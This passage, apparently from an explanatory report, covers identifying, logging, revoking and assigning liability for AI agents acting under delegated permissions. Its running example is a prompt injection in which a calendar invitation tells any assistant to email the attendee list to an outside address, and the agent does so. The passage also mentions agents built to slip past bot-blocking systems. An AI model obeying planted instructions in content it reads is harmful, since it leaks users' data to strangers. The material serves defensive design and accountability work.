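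An agent's ID can be faked, just as a car's license plate can. Chan and colleagues consider three attacks. An attacker could alter an ID on its way to a service, which encryption in transit addresses, or invent an ID in another company's name, which a digital signature addresses. An attacker could also attach a genuine ID to a different agent. To prevent this, the system has to tie the ID to each request or output. Otherwise, an innocent user may have to defend themselves against a false accusation without the expertise to find the flaw. Chan and colleagues therefore advise investigators not to rely on IDs alone. Delegation chains can also be forged, which is another reason for caution.

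The language model shouldn't control its own identifier. Bucci and colleagues want identifying information kept where the agent can't lose or change it. In practice, the operator's ordinary software would add the identifier after the model writes its request.

### The record that would settle Alice's dispute

If Alice's agent used a token that names only her, her provider's log might contain this:

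```text
10:14:01  alice@example.com  moved event   project meeting, 10 Dec to 11 Dec
10:14:11  alice@example.com  sent message  7 recipients
```

A fuller record of the second line could look like this:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-12-07T10:14:11Z",
  "errand": "e-3391",
  "delegations": [
    { "from": "alice@example.com",
      "to": "meeting-agent/run-81c4",
      "permission": "edit events, send mail",
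      "time": "2026-12-07T10:13:40Z" },
    { "from": "meeting-agent/run-81c4",
      "to": "drafting-agent/run-20f7",
      "permission": "send mail",
      "time": "2026-12-07T10:14:02Z" }
  ],
  "actor": "drafting-agent/run-20f7",
  "deployment": "operator-release-2026-12-01",
  "request": { "action": "send mail", "recipients": 7, "message": "m-7718" },
  "decision": { "result": "allow", "rule": "mail-12" },
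  "approval": null,
  "read": ["alice-instruction-1", "invitation-482"]
}
```

The `delegations` field records who gave which permission to whom, and when. Ordinary logs omit this even when only people are involved. In another version of Bucci and colleagues' shared-file example, Alice adds Carol at Bob's request. The log shows that Alice changed the file's permissions but not that Bob asked her to. If Carol then misuses the file and Alice doesn't know her, Alice has nobody to hold responsible.

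A request and the permission behind it should be in one record, under one signature. The threat model by Bucci and colleagues reports a system that signed the permissions and the request separately. An attacker attached a different request to a valid set of permissions. The developers fixed this with a single signature covering both. Otsuka and colleagues find a similar gap in the Model Context Protocol, where a tool call contains no verifiable reference to the consent or policy check that justified it.

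The `decision` field records the outcome of the policy check. The software that carries out or blocks the request should keep its own record, because an action with no matching decision is a sign that something bypassed the check. The `approval` field would contain what Alice saw and clicked, but it is empty here because nobody asked her to approve the action. Payment systems are ahead in recording approval. South describes a Google protocol for purchases by agents in which the user signs a statement of what they want. A second signed statement covers the specific basket, and the agent can produce that one itself if the basket meets conditions the user set in advance.

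The `read` field lists the material the agents had read. Alice's investigator opens invitation 482 and finds an instruction for any assistant to send the attendee list to the outside address. If the address appears nowhere else in the material, this instruction is the only likely cause of the email, though that isn't strict proof. A system like CaMeL, which tracks where each value comes from, could record the source of the address directly.

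| Question | Log that names only Alice | Full record |
|---|---|---|
| What happened, and when? | The meeting moved and an email went to seven people | The same |
| Did Alice send the email herself? | Can't tell | No, a run of the drafting agent did |
| How did that agent get permission? | Can't tell | From the meeting agent, which had it from Alice |
| Did Alice approve this email? | Can't tell | No approval on record |
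| Where did the outside address come from? | Can't tell | Almost certainly the invitation |
| Did other customers' agents read the same invitation? | Can't tell | Yes or no, after a search of their records |
| Why did the model obey the invitation? | Can't tell | Can't tell |
| Who should make good the harm? | Can't tell | Not settled, but the evidence is there |

### Who writes the log

No single company can produce the full record. The mail provider has the request and the token, the authorization server has Alice's grant, and only the operator has her instruction, the invitation as the agent received it, and the run number. An investigator has to join the three logs, but Otsuka and colleagues find no standard that makes different companies' logs consistent or even possible to cross-reference. An identifier for the whole task, like the one in the actor-chain draft by Prasad and colleagues,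 would help a great deal if each company recorded it.

The operator also has a motive to alter its part of the record, which may show that its agent was at fault. An agent running on Alice's computer with her permissions may be able to delete its log as easily as any other file. The agent should therefore be unable to edit the log, which a separate broker or gateway can write instead.

In a hash chain, each log entry includes a hash of the one before, which makes later changes visible, as the running summary in the actor-chain draft does. An operator that controls the entire log can still alter an entry and recalculate the chain from that point onwards. It can rule this out by sending the latest hash to an outside party every hour, because a rewritten chain would not match the hashes already sent. These measures don't reveal an action that the operator never logged, but comparing its log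 with another party's might. For example, if the mail provider's log shows seven recipients and the operator's shows six, the difference needs to be explained.

Otsuka and colleagues also describe trusted execution environments, which are areas of a processor that even the machine's owner can't tamper with. These environments can prove which code is running, so an operator could show an outsider that its logging software is the version an auditor inspected. But the hardware will still run an agent that a malicious invitation has hijacked.

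Alice could also have her own copy. In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing from the consultancy Public Digital, Loosemore (2026) suggests that a service check an agent's permission, keep the evidence and send the person a receipt, so that they can see and challenge what the agent did. With a receipt from the mail provider, Alice would have learned about the seventh recipient within seconds, without relying on the operator. The receipt couldn't have shown the invitation's role, because the provider doesn't know what the agent read before writing the email.

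Few agents currently provide anything close to the full record. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent agents and found that ten gave users detailed traces of their actions. Twelve had no usage monitoring, or only notified users when they reached a limit. Companies that deploy agents often can't see what their agents do either. A 2026 industry survey cited by Otsuka and colleagues found that organisations monitored or secured 47.1% of their agents on average, and that 24.4% of organisations could see everything their agents sent to each other.

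### How often agents identify themselves

A website can record that an agent used it only if it can recognise agents. Staufer and colleagues looked at how the 30 agents present themselves to the sites they visit, as of the end of 2025.

| What the developer's documentation shows | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A stable name and a list of internet addresses that sites can check | 7 |
| A name like that of the Chrome browser, sent from a home or local address | 6 |
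| A cryptographic signature on each request | 1 |
| No stated policy of disclosing by default that it is an AI | 21 |

The rows overlap, and they don't cover every agent. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent is the one that signed its requests. The figures come from public documents and correspondence with developers, not from tests of how the agents behave, so some of the 21 may disclose what they are without having a written policy. Still, developers had four weeks to correct the entries, and only four made substantive comments. Browser Use even advertises that its agent gets past systems for blocking bots and browses "like a human". Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity because its Comet browser didn't identify itself as an agent.

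The signatures follow the method that Web Bot Auth is standardising. The bot's owner publishes its public key at a fixed place on its own web domain, so any site can check the signatures (Rijo, *Explaining Web Bot Auth*, 2026). A signature identifies the bot much more reliably than a name in a header, which anyone can copy.

Signing has spread since the Index. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, describes in *The age of agents* how it recognises a class of "signed agents". In *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (2026), Rijo reports that Meta began signing some of its Muse agent's requests around 12 October 2026, without announcing it. The bot-detection company DataDome noticed the signatures, but few of Muse's requests were signed. There seems to be no newer count as broad as the Index, so it is hard to say how far signing has spread overall.

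*FP-Agent* (2026), a study of how to recognise browsing agents by their behaviour, points out that voluntary signing doesn't work on agents that choose not to identify themselves. Loosemore expects some agents to keep working inside the customer's own browser. A signature also doesn't prove that a language model was involved, because a simple script can use an agent's identity, as *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) notes. This hardly matters to Alice, who would want to find the operator whether a script or a language model had acted.

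A more serious limit is that the signature identifies the operator but not Alice. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) says that servers see an intermediary that hides the user. If one of the operator's customers abuses an online shop, the shop has to block all 10,000 or put up with the abuse. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) reports a remedy called a Hashed User ID, which lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent.

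### What the record gives away

A record detailed enough to settle Alice's dispute also shows whom she meets, what she reads and which companies she uses. The chain of agents also reveals the operator's suppliers, which was part of the concern Jeff Lombardo raised on the OAuth mailing list.

Chan and colleagues (2024) warn that reduced anonymity can endanger people's safety and discourage whistleblowers. They also warn that sites could track an agent's ID across the web, as advertisers already do with cookies. An assistant that has worked for a user for years would reveal a lot about that person, and businesses or governments could try to influence them through it. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes that agents declare their identity, the user they represent and their intent to web servers. If that declaration included the user's real name, an agent looking up a disease would give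 every site it visited the user's name and the disease they were worried about.

One reply is to give each service a different identifier for the same person. The operator could keep a secret key $k$ and compute

$$\text{identifier} = \text{HMAC}(k, \text{user}, \text{service})$$

HMAC is the keyed function that macaroons use. The shop always gets the same string for Alice, so it can block her or report her to the operator. Her mail provider gets a different string, and the two companies can't match them, but the operator can because it has the key. An ordinary hash of her email address would offer little protection, since anyone with a list of addresses could hash them all and look for a match.

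With separate identifiers, services can no longer work out by themselves that one agent is causing trouble at all of them, and that ability was a large part of the case for agent IDs. They have to send their complaints to the operator and trust it to connect them. Separate identifiers also fail if the requests identify Alice, for example through her delivery address.

Selective disclosure lets an agent prove one fact and withhold the rest. For example, it might prove that it acts for a verified adult without revealing who. South points to zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for doing this, but says fitting them into existing identity standards and regulations is a significant challenge. Otsuka and colleagues add that the proofs hide what a credential contains but not when or where an agent used it. Across a company's agents, those records reveal the company's activity. A useful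 audit has to link these events, but linking them compromises privacy, and Otsuka and colleagues find no framework that provides both.

Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary hold users' identities and reveal one only when there is good reason, much as internet providers do in criminal investigations. Somebody would have to decide what counts as a good reason, and a break-in at the intermediary would expose every user's identity at once.

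Bucci and colleagues question whether anyone needs to see the whole chain, since each party has to know only whom it delegated to. If the translation agent misbehaves, Alice turns to the meeting agent's operator, which turns to whoever it engaged, and so on. The names in the log can be opaque strings or private nicknames that only the party that chose them, or an auditor later given the key, can interpret. This exposes much less information, but it works only if every company in the chain still exists, has kept its records and answers when asked.

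How much to record should depend on what the agent is doing. Chan and colleagues think IDs are most worthwhile when an agent makes large payments or contacts people. They would still let agents without IDs use services, perhaps with a limit on requests. An agent that only reads public web pages has little need to identify whom it works for.

Alice's errand includes an email to seven people, so it should be properly recorded. Her mail provider already knows who she is, so naming her in its log doesn't reduce her privacy. The provider doesn't need the names of the operator's suppliers or a list of what the agent read. It could log the errand number and an opaque identifier for the run, while the operator keeps the rest and releases it if Alice disputes something. The provider and the operator would have to agree on how long to keep these records, because Alice may not hear about the seventh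 recipient for months.

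## Withdrawing an agent's authority

At 10:20 Alice checks her sent mail and finds the outside address among the seven recipients. She wants to stop the agent before it writes to that address again. Revocation means ending authority before it expires, but people use the word for four different things: invalidating one token, ending the grant behind it, cutting one link in a delegation chain, and stopping work an agent has already queued.

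Suppose the meeting agent has also asked the mail provider to send all seven people a reminder at 8:00 on Friday. Each kind of revocation leaves something in place.

| What ends | How it could happen here | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| One token | The provider invalidates the meeting agent's current access token | The agent's software uses its refresh token to get another |
| The grant | Alice removes the agent on her provider's account page | The drafting agent may still have a working token from an earlier token exchange |
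| One link in the chain | The operator stops the meeting agent from using the drafting agent | The meeting agent can still send mail itself |
| Queued work | The provider deletes the reminder | Either agent can schedule a new one |

If the provider does only the first of these, the agent's next request fails, but its software treats the refusal as a routine expiry and fetches a new token. The grant still exists, and the drafting agent still has its own token. The reminder will go out on Friday even if every token is invalid by then, because the provider checked the agent's permission when it accepted the message and may not check again.

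Closing an account doesn't reliably end the access that depends on it. Granola's *Post mortem Google Workspace session logout vulnerability* (2025) explains that people who logged in to its app with a company Google account kept their access until they logged out, even if the company suspended or deleted that account. Granola fixed this within three weeks of a researcher's report.

### How a service finds out

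Self-contained tokens, which list their own permissions, are fast to check because the calendar server can verify the signature without contacting another server. But the signature remains valid after Alice changes her mind, and the authorization server can't alter a copy that the agent already has. The calendar server will accept the token until it expires, unless it is notified of the withdrawal some other way.

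If tokens expire quickly, the authorization server doesn't have to tell the calendar server that an agent's authority has been withdrawn, so the authority ends even if the two servers can't communicate. However, agents have to refresh their tokens more often, and they stop working if the authorization server is down for longer than a token lasts. Bucci and colleagues point out that a time limit only approximates the real rule, which is that authority should end when the reason for it does. They call it "ghost execution" when valid credentials keep authorising actions after the task is over. An operator can prevent this by cancelling an agent's tokens as soon as it finishes a task.

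The operator can revoke the agent's tokens through the authorization server's revocation endpoint, an address defined by RFC 7009, an OAuth standard from 2013. The agent's software sends a token to this address, and the server invalidates it. If it is a refresh token, the server should also invalidate the access tokens from the same grant, if it can. If it is an access token, the server may leave the refresh token valid. The endpoint is meant for the program that holds the token, so Alice has to use her provider's account page instead. Revocation under RFC 7009 changes only the authorization server's records, and the standard does not specify how the change reaches the calendar server.

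RFC 7662, from 2015, lets the calendar server check whether a token is still valid by sending it to the authorization server, which replies with a field called `active`, set to true or false. If the calendar server checks the token on every request, a withdrawal takes effect almost at once. But 10,000 agents each making two calls a second would generate 20,000 queries a second. Reusing each answer for a minute cuts this to about 167, but an agent whose token is no longer valid could then make up to 120 more calls.

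The calendar server also needs a policy for when the authorization server doesn't respond. Bucci and colleagues report that most systems let the agent continue. They think a service should refuse by default and allow exceptions, such as emergency access, only where somebody has justified them.

With pushed events, the authorization server sends notices without being asked. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework standardises how one company sends another signed notices about security events, and its Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines notices about login sessions, for example that a session has ended. A calendar server that receives these notices can keep checking self-contained tokens by itself and reject the few that a notice covers. But both companies have to support the system, and someone has to detect the problem before the server can send a notice.

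Microsoft has a similar mechanism in Entra ID. Everywan, in a company blog post, lists the five events that trigger it:

- an administrator or system deletes or disables the account
- the user's password changes
- the user starts using multi-factor authentication
- an administrator revokes all the user's refresh tokens
- Microsoft's software rates the user as high-risk

Everywan objects that nothing on the list means "this user's computer is infected", so that fact has to be conveyed through the risk rating. The list also suits agents poorly. As with passwords, an administrator could use it to stop Alice's meeting agent only by revoking all her refresh tokens, which would cut off her other apps too.

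### Calls made after the decision to stop

If an agent makes $v$ calls a second and the service keeps accepting its token for $t$ seconds after Alice decides to stop it, the number of further calls is at most

$$\text{exposure} = v \times t$$

An agent making two calls a second can make $2 \times 3{,}600 = 7{,}200$ more calls with a token that has 60 minutes left. If a revocation reaches the service in 30 seconds, the agent can make 60 more calls.

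| How the service stops accepting the token | Further calls, at two a second |
|---|---|
| It expires in 60 minutes | 7,200 |
| It expires in 5 minutes | 600 |
| The service checks with the issuer and reuses answers for a minute | 120 |
| A pushed event arrives after 30 seconds | 60 |
| The service checks every call with the issuer | Only calls already under way |

Even in the last row, a request and a withdrawal can cross in transit, a race that Bucci and colleagues consider unavoidable. Delays can also add up. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026), a design for revoking agents' authority, suggests budgeting for the lifetime of stale information plus the time a withdrawal takes to spread. If a withdrawal reaches the authorization server 30 seconds late, and the calendar server has just stored an answer for a minute, the agent can make 180 calls after the withdrawal.

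A live refresh token removes the benefit of short expiry. Suppose access tokens last five minutes, but nobody cancels the refresh token, which lasts six months. The agent's software can renew its access every five minutes and make another 600 calls each time. Over 180 days, that comes to

$$2 \times 86{,}400 \times 180 = 31{,}104{,}000 \text{ calls}$$

Cancelling the refresh token brings the figure back to at most 600. Microsoft's actor tokens had no refresh token, but nobody could revoke them during the 24 hours they were valid.

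These figures count time from when somebody decides to act, and detection often takes longer than revocation. In the Drift breach, the intruder exported data for ten days before Salesloft revoked any tokens, and Krebs on Security (2025) reported that many companies were still racing to invalidate theirs on 1 September.

A count of calls also doesn't reflect how much harm each one can do, since one call can delete a database while a thousand others may only look for a free hour. It makes sense for Alice's provider to accept five-minute tokens for viewing events but check with the issuer before it sends mail or deletes anything. This keeps the number of queries low without letting a revoked token be used for dangerous operations.

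### Which sub-agents have to stop

Alice also has an invoicing agent, under a separate grant, which uses the same drafting agent to write to her clients. When she withdraws the meeting agent's authority, the operator has to decide what happens to the drafting agent and the translation agent it brought in.

It could stop every agent below the meeting agent, but that would also stop Alice's invoices. It could instead stop only the agents on its own servers, but then the translation agent, which belongs to another company, would keep its permission. Liu and colleagues call the first error over-revocation and the second under-revocation.

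Their rule is that an agent keeps its authority as long as at least one unbroken path of valid delegations leads to it from a recognised source, such as Alice. Let $G$ be the network of delegations, $R$ the links that somebody has withdrawn, and $\text{reach}(G)$ the agents that authority can reach. The agents that have to stop are

$$\text{reach}(G) \setminus \text{reach}(G \setminus R)$$

The drafting agent can continue because authority still reaches it through the invoicing agent. Without the invoicing agent, both the drafting and translation agents would have to stop, whichever company ran them. In VERA, each company signs the delegations it makes and the withdrawals it orders, so a service can check who lost authority without consulting a central registry.

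Liu and colleagues replayed 1,960 withdrawals in workflows built with LangGraph, a toolkit for programs that combine several agents. Stopping everything below the withdrawn link was right in 35.7% of cases, and stopping only within one organisation's domain was right in 49.0%. VERA was right every time because its rule defines the right answer. The researchers also designed the workflows, so the percentages show that the errors are easy to produce but don't measure how common they are in companies.

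The result depends on which delegations the operator puts into the network. The drafting agent brought in the translation agent only for the meeting email. But if the operator puts all Alice's delegations into one network, a path still leads to the translation agent through the invoicing agent and the drafting agent, so the translation agent keeps permission to write to Claire and Denis. To avoid this unwanted result, the operator should apply the rule separately to each permission, which Liu and colleagues' definitions allow. No path then remains for "email the attendees", so the drafting and translation agents both lose that permission, while the drafting agent keeps "email clients".

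The rule protects Alice from an agent she distrusts only if she revokes all of its access. Suppose she learns that the drafting agent leaks what it reads, and she tells the operator only to stop the meeting agent from using it. VERA still lets the drafting agent work on her invoices, where it can leak her clients' details. Liu and colleagues accept that revoking an agent entirely is appropriate in cases such as a stolen key. Alice may not know that her invoicing agent also uses the drafting agent, so the operator should show her the paths that remain before she confirms.

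If she then withdraws both links at once, the software has to work out their combined effect. Withdrawing either link alone stops no agent, because the other link remains. A program that works out the effect of each withdrawal separately and combines the results would therefore leave the drafting agent running without a valid path. In tests on random networks, this shortcut missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases.

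The rule is plainly wrong when an agent needs two people's approval. Suppose a company lets its payment agent transfer money only while both Alice and Bob authorise it. If Alice withdraws her approval, a path from Bob remains, so the rule would let the payments continue. Liu and colleagues exclude policies of this kind from their design.

In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) list the smallest combinations of grants that would justify an agent's work. The agent may continue only if at least one combination doesn't include the withdrawn grant. If Alice withdraws her grant and either her approval or Bob's is enough, the list is {Alice}, {Bob}, and the agent may continue under Bob's grant. If the agent needs both approvals, the only combination is {Alice, Bob}, and it must stop. An agent that continues must explicitly switch to the remaining grant, so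 that it can't keep using Alice's authority.

### Work already in the queue

Neither calculation covers Alice's Friday reminder, because the reminder is a stored message, not an agent. The operator could try to cancel the task that created it. But Zhu and Wang point out that cancellation in the Model Context Protocol, and in A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, is a request to stop and doesn't prove that anything has stopped. They cite experiments in which agent software left orphaned tasks running after a cancellation and repeated work it had already done.

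Zhu and Wang propose a fence, which means that the service carrying out an action checks that the authority for it is still valid at the moment it acts. Once Alice withdraws the grant, the mail provider refuses to send anything that depends on it, including messages it accepted earlier. In Zhu and Wang's tests, an already scheduled action went through in three runs without a fence. Two of those runs only cancelled the task, and the third only withdrew the authority at its source. Runs with a fence blocked the same kind of action. The tests involved no real outside services, so they support the logic of the design but don't show that a mail provider could easily adopt it.

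It is harder to confirm that a job has ended when it spans several companies. The operator may correctly report that it has nothing left to send, and the translation company may correctly report that it has nothing waiting, while a message is still on its way from one to the other. Zhu and Wang therefore have each company account for every message it has handed over or accepted. Their system reports that the authority has ended only if the accounts match. If a company doesn't answer, the system reports the result as "indeterminate", however long the operator waits. This is more accurate than telling Alice that her agent has stopped because the operator sent a cancellation.

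Uncertainty can also cause new mistakes. Zhou and Zhang note that when an acknowledgement goes missing, an agent may be unable to determine whether its message arrived, and a retry can repeat the action. An operator withdrawing authority therefore has to look for scheduled retries as well as new work.

### Stolen Claude sessions and company Gmail

In late August 2026, Anthropic told some Claude users that it had signed them out because an infostealer, malware that copies saved passwords and browser cookies, had probably stolen their login sessions. Zorz (2026) explains in *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions* that two-factor authentication protects only the login, so an attacker with a copied session cookie counts as already logged in.

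*Stolen Claude session cookies can reach corporate Gmail* (Despertar Matinal, 2 September 2026) claimed in its headline that stolen sessions could reach company mail through grants that "no IT admin can revoke". The evidence supports parts of this claim.

Anthropic confirmed the theft and some of the misuse in a notice that *Infostealers Are Hijacking Claude Sessions and Draining Subscriptions* (Paganini, 2026) quotes at length. According to the notice, someone had picked the Claude sessions out of a larger set of stolen data and started using them, and victims might have seen their usage limits run down while they were away. Anthropic ended the stolen sessions, removed saved payment cards and refunded unauthorised charges. The passages that Paganini and Zorz quote contain nothing about Gmail or Claude's connectors.

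Despertar Matinal adds that some hijacked accounts "held standing access into corporate Gmail and Drive". An intruder could have used that access to read company mail, but this does not show that anyone did.

Such access is technically plausible. Bold Security's *Account Confusion Risk in Claude Connectors Allows Corporate Data Exfiltration* examined Claude's connection to Slack, a workplace messaging service. Anthropic's servers store the user's Slack token, refresh it and attach it to each request, so anyone who controls the Claude session can use the connection without seeing the token. If Gmail connectors work the same way, an intruder could have asked Claude to search the victim's mail, and Google would have received an ordinary request from Anthropic.

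Administrators can, in at least some cases, revoke the access that users have given to outside apps. Google's documentation for Workspace, its service for organisations, explains how administrators can list the outside apps that have accessed the organisation's data, with each app's scopes and number of users. They can block any of these apps. If they restrict a service such as Gmail, Google revokes the tokens of apps they haven't marked as trusted. Push Security's *Investigating user delegated OAuth tokens in Google Workspace* adds that administrators can look up the apps connected to one person's account.

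Administrators do have less control than this may suggest:

- By default, Google lets users connect any outside app. Details of a new app typically take 24 to 48 hours to appear, and changes to the settings can take up to a day.
- Revoking a token doesn't block the app. 1Password's *Block third-party apps in Google Workspace* warns that the user can simply grant access again.
- The service may be unable to tell whose Claude account has the grant. Bold Security found that Slack receives the same client identifier for every Claude user, so an employee's personal account looks just like the company's. An administrator who blocks that identifier cuts off both.
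- An administrator at the employee's company can't use Google's settings to end a stolen session in a personal Claude account.

An administrator could have cut Claude off from company Gmail, but might not have known which Claude accounts had access. This weakness exists because the grant isn't linked to the account that uses it.

Signing a user out of Claude also leaves the grant at Google in place. If the malware is still on the computer when the user logs in again, it can copy the new session, and the intruder regains access to the mailbox without another consent screen. Anthropic therefore advised victims to remove the malware first. Disconnecting Gmail until the computer was clean would also have blocked this route to the mailbox.

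Old sessions can be useful to thieves for a long time. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* counted 561 Anthropic session tokens in a collection of infostealer data released on Telegram on 2 August 2026. Of these, 164 hadn't expired. Some of those may have stopped working because their owners had logged out, so 164 is an upper limit on the number a thief could have used.

### What revocation cannot undo

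Revoking an agent's authority prevents later actions but doesn't undo earlier ones. Alice's email is already in seven inboxes. She can warn the attendees and ask the stranger to delete the list, but she can't make the stranger do it. If an agent has copied a password, somebody has to change it. If it has completed a payment, getting the money back takes a separate transaction and usually the cooperation of a bank or the recipient.

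Copies also remain with parties that had permission to make them. Zhou and Zhang note that an agent's stored results can outlast its access to the source. Bold Security describes an employee who connects a personal Claude account to the company's Slack. The company's messages become part of the employee's chat history, which stays available after they leave the job. The company can end the grant, but the revocation request defined in RFC 7009 invalidates a token and includes no instruction to delete data. Alice would need a separate promise from the operator to erase what its agents had copied.

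A mail provider could hold messages back briefly, as Railway now does with deletions. Alice's agent sent the email at 10:14 and she found the outside address at 10:20, so a ten-minute delay would have let her stop it. The delay would matter little for most mail, but it would be a nuisance for a one-time login code.

### When the delegator can't decide

All these mechanisms assume that Alice, or somebody acting for her, can withdraw the authority. Suppose an agent pays her bills while she is unconscious in hospital. Her grant is valid, her tokens refresh on time and every payment passes its checks. Bucci and colleagues argue that authorization systems lack a fact they need here, which is whether the person behind a grant can still authorise, redirect or revoke an action when the agent carries it out. They call this "subject agency state".

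When an employee leaves, the departure has a clear date, and the employer can report it and disable the account. Dementia has no such date, and a person who is losing the ability to judge an agent's actions may also be losing the ability to notice when to stop it. Bucci and colleagues point out that revocation handles dementia badly, because no single event triggers revocation and the person who would have to start it is unable to do so.

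If an agent's authority lapsed unless Alice confirmed it every month, the agent couldn't keep acting for years after she had lost interest or died. But her rent payments would also stop in the second month of a hospital stay, when she most needs them. She would tire of frequent confirmations, as people do of other prompts, and a click doesn't prove she understood what she was renewing.

A safer agent would fall back to fewer permissions when Alice stops responding. It could keep paying her usual landlord the usual amount, but refuse to pay new recipients, send larger sums or make investments. Bucci and colleagues want an agent to refer such changes to a designated person. Alice could name her sister in advance and give her the power to pause the agent or narrow its permissions, but not to widen them. If her sister made a mistake, Alice would lose some convenience, but a dishonest sister couldn't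 use the agent to take her money.

Alice has to set this up while she is well, and her bank has to recognise her sister's authority. The bank also must not treat silence as incapacity, because Alice may just be on a long flight. Monitoring her closely enough to tell the difference would reveal far more about her health than a bank needs to know.

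## Who answers for what an agent does

Alice has stopped her agent, but a stranger still has the attendee list. Suppose an attendee loses a client because of the leak and wants compensation. Accountability means somebody can identify a responsible principal, show them the evidence and make them answer. The responsible principal is the person or organisation that must answer for an action, not the program that carried it out.

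### From a credential to a responsible principal

The hope that a good identity scheme will provide accountability rests on an argument like this:

1. The request used this credential.
2. This principal delegated the credential to the agent.
3. The action fell within what the principal authorised.
4. So the principal answers for the action.

In Alice's case, the mail provider's log shows a token issued under her grant. She approved the grant, and it covered sending mail, so under this argument she would answer for the leak.

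The first premise isn't enough when a token is stolen. When the intruder used Drift's tokens, the customers' records attributed the queries to Drift's connection. The requests did use Drift's credential, so the premise was true, but the argument also requires that Drift sent them, which a bearer token can't establish. A token tied to a key is better evidence of who sent a request, but not when the intruder's code runs inside the service, as it did at Klue.

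The second premise fails if the delegation chain is forged. In a splicing attack, an honest server signs a token that falsely shows Bob's expenses agent working for Alice. A forged chain can lead an investigator to accuse somebody innocent. A chain can also be genuine but omit somebody who contributed, for example when the drafting agent relays another agent's text.

The third premise equates what a service permits with what the principal wanted. The email the agent sent because of the invitation was within scope, but Alice had asked only for an email to the attendees. The same thing can happen without an attacker. If Alice types "let everyone know" and the agent emails all 900 people at her company, it has misread her instruction without exceeding its scope.

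Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if whoever authorises an action must answer for it. That rule has exceptions. If an employee sends an email as part of her job, her employer may have to answer for it, and a customer who uses a product as directed doesn't usually pay for the harm its defects cause. These exceptions come from law and contracts, so nobody can settle them from a log.

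A good record can prove which key signed a request, which grant a server issued a token under, and what Alice's screen displayed when she approved it, but it can't prove what she meant by "everyone", whether the operator should have foreseen the mistake, or who should pay.

### The candidates

Since an agent can't answer for its own actions, Bucci and colleagues consider whether responsibility lies with the person who gave the agent its task, the agent's provider or developer, or the providers of the model and tools. A company that deploys an agent for its staff or customers should be considered too. The table lists evidence that would suggest each of them was responsible for the leaked attendee list.

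| Candidate | Evidence |
|---|---|
| User (Alice) | Her instruction included the outside address, or she approved a screen that displayed it |
| Deploying organisation (her employer, if it set up the agent for staff) | It turned off a check on recipients, or its standing instructions told the agent to copy in outsiders |
| Agent provider (the operator) | Customers with different settings had the same leak, because the operator's software let text from an invitation determine the recipients |
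| Model developer | The model obeyed the same text in several companies' products, while other models in those products ignored it |
| Tool provider | The agent requested six recipients, but the mail tool added a seventh |

The evidence may implicate several of them. If the model followed the instructions in the invitation, its developer may be partly at fault, but the operator also chose to give that model access to email. The stranger who wrote the invitation is more to blame than anyone in the table. But the stranger gave the agent no authority and may be impossible to find, so the injured attendee will probably pursue a company that can be found.

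### Responsibility along the chain

Bucci and colleagues want responsibility to follow the same path as permission. In their example, Alice delegates access to Bob, who delegates to Carol, who delegates to Dave. If Dave misuses the access, the record shows Alice that the request came through her delegation to Bob. She holds Bob responsible and tells him that the request came through his delegation to Carol. Bob then holds Carol responsible, and Carol holds Dave responsible. Alice doesn't need to know who Dave is, and no system has to maintain a universally recognised identity for him.

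In Alice's errand, the operator runs both the meeting agent and the drafting agent and must answer for them, so neither agent would be a link in this chain of responsibility.

Businesses already pass claims on to their suppliers in this way. US agency law similarly makes an agent who appoints a subagent responsible to the principal for what the subagent does (American Law Institute, *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, 2006).

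But the chain may not cover the full loss if one party in it can't pay or has limited its liability. Suppose Alice loses $5,000 through the translation company's mistake, but the operator's terms limit its liability to one month's fee of $20. She may recover only $20, even if the translation company could afford the full amount, because she has no contract with it. The injured attendee is worse off, because they delegated nothing to anyone and would have to base a claim on something other than the chain, such as the law of negligence.

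### Agency law and programs

Agency law determines when one person's actions bind another. Under the Restatement, an agent has actual authority if they reasonably believe, based on what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants them to take the action. Apparent authority exists if an outsider reasonably believes that someone may act for the principal, and if that belief can be traced to something the principal said or did.

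Suppose Alice tells a human assistant to book a meeting room that costs nothing, and he books one for $400. He has no actual authority to spend money. But if she has told the room company that he handles her bookings, he may have apparent authority, and she may have to pay. She could then try to recover the money from him.

Approving an OAuth grant is a little like telling the room company about the assistant, so Alice might be bound by any request within the grant, even one she didn't want. The case against her is weaker if a thief uses a stolen token, because the thief created the false impression.

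The analogy is imperfect because a program isn't legally an agent. The Restatement's commentary calls computer programs "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". American statutes use the term "electronic agent" but treat the program in much the same way. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), which 49 states have adopted, an electronic agent is a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the programs were doing. Alice therefore can't get out of the $400 booking just because she never saw it.

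The federal E-SIGN Act (2000) also recognises contracts made by electronic agents if the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Under the uniform act, a party can prove attribution in any manner, including by showing how well a security procedure works, so a credential's design affects its value as evidence. A signature from a key that only the operator's software could use is much more persuasive than a login with a password that Alice had given to three programs.

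The uniform act also lets an individual undo some mistakes made while dealing with another party's program, if that program gave no chance to prevent or correct them. This could help Alice if she typed the wrong date on the room company's website, but it doesn't clearly help her if her own agent entered it.

Companies have tried to disown their programs' mistakes. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia heard a dispute over what a chatbot on the airline's website had told a customer. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. It said that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket, even after travelling. In fact, the airline didn't reduce fares after travel, as another page of its website explained, and it refused Moffatt's claim.

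Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot said. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the claim "a remarkable submission". It held the airline responsible for everything on its website and found that it hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Air Canada had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

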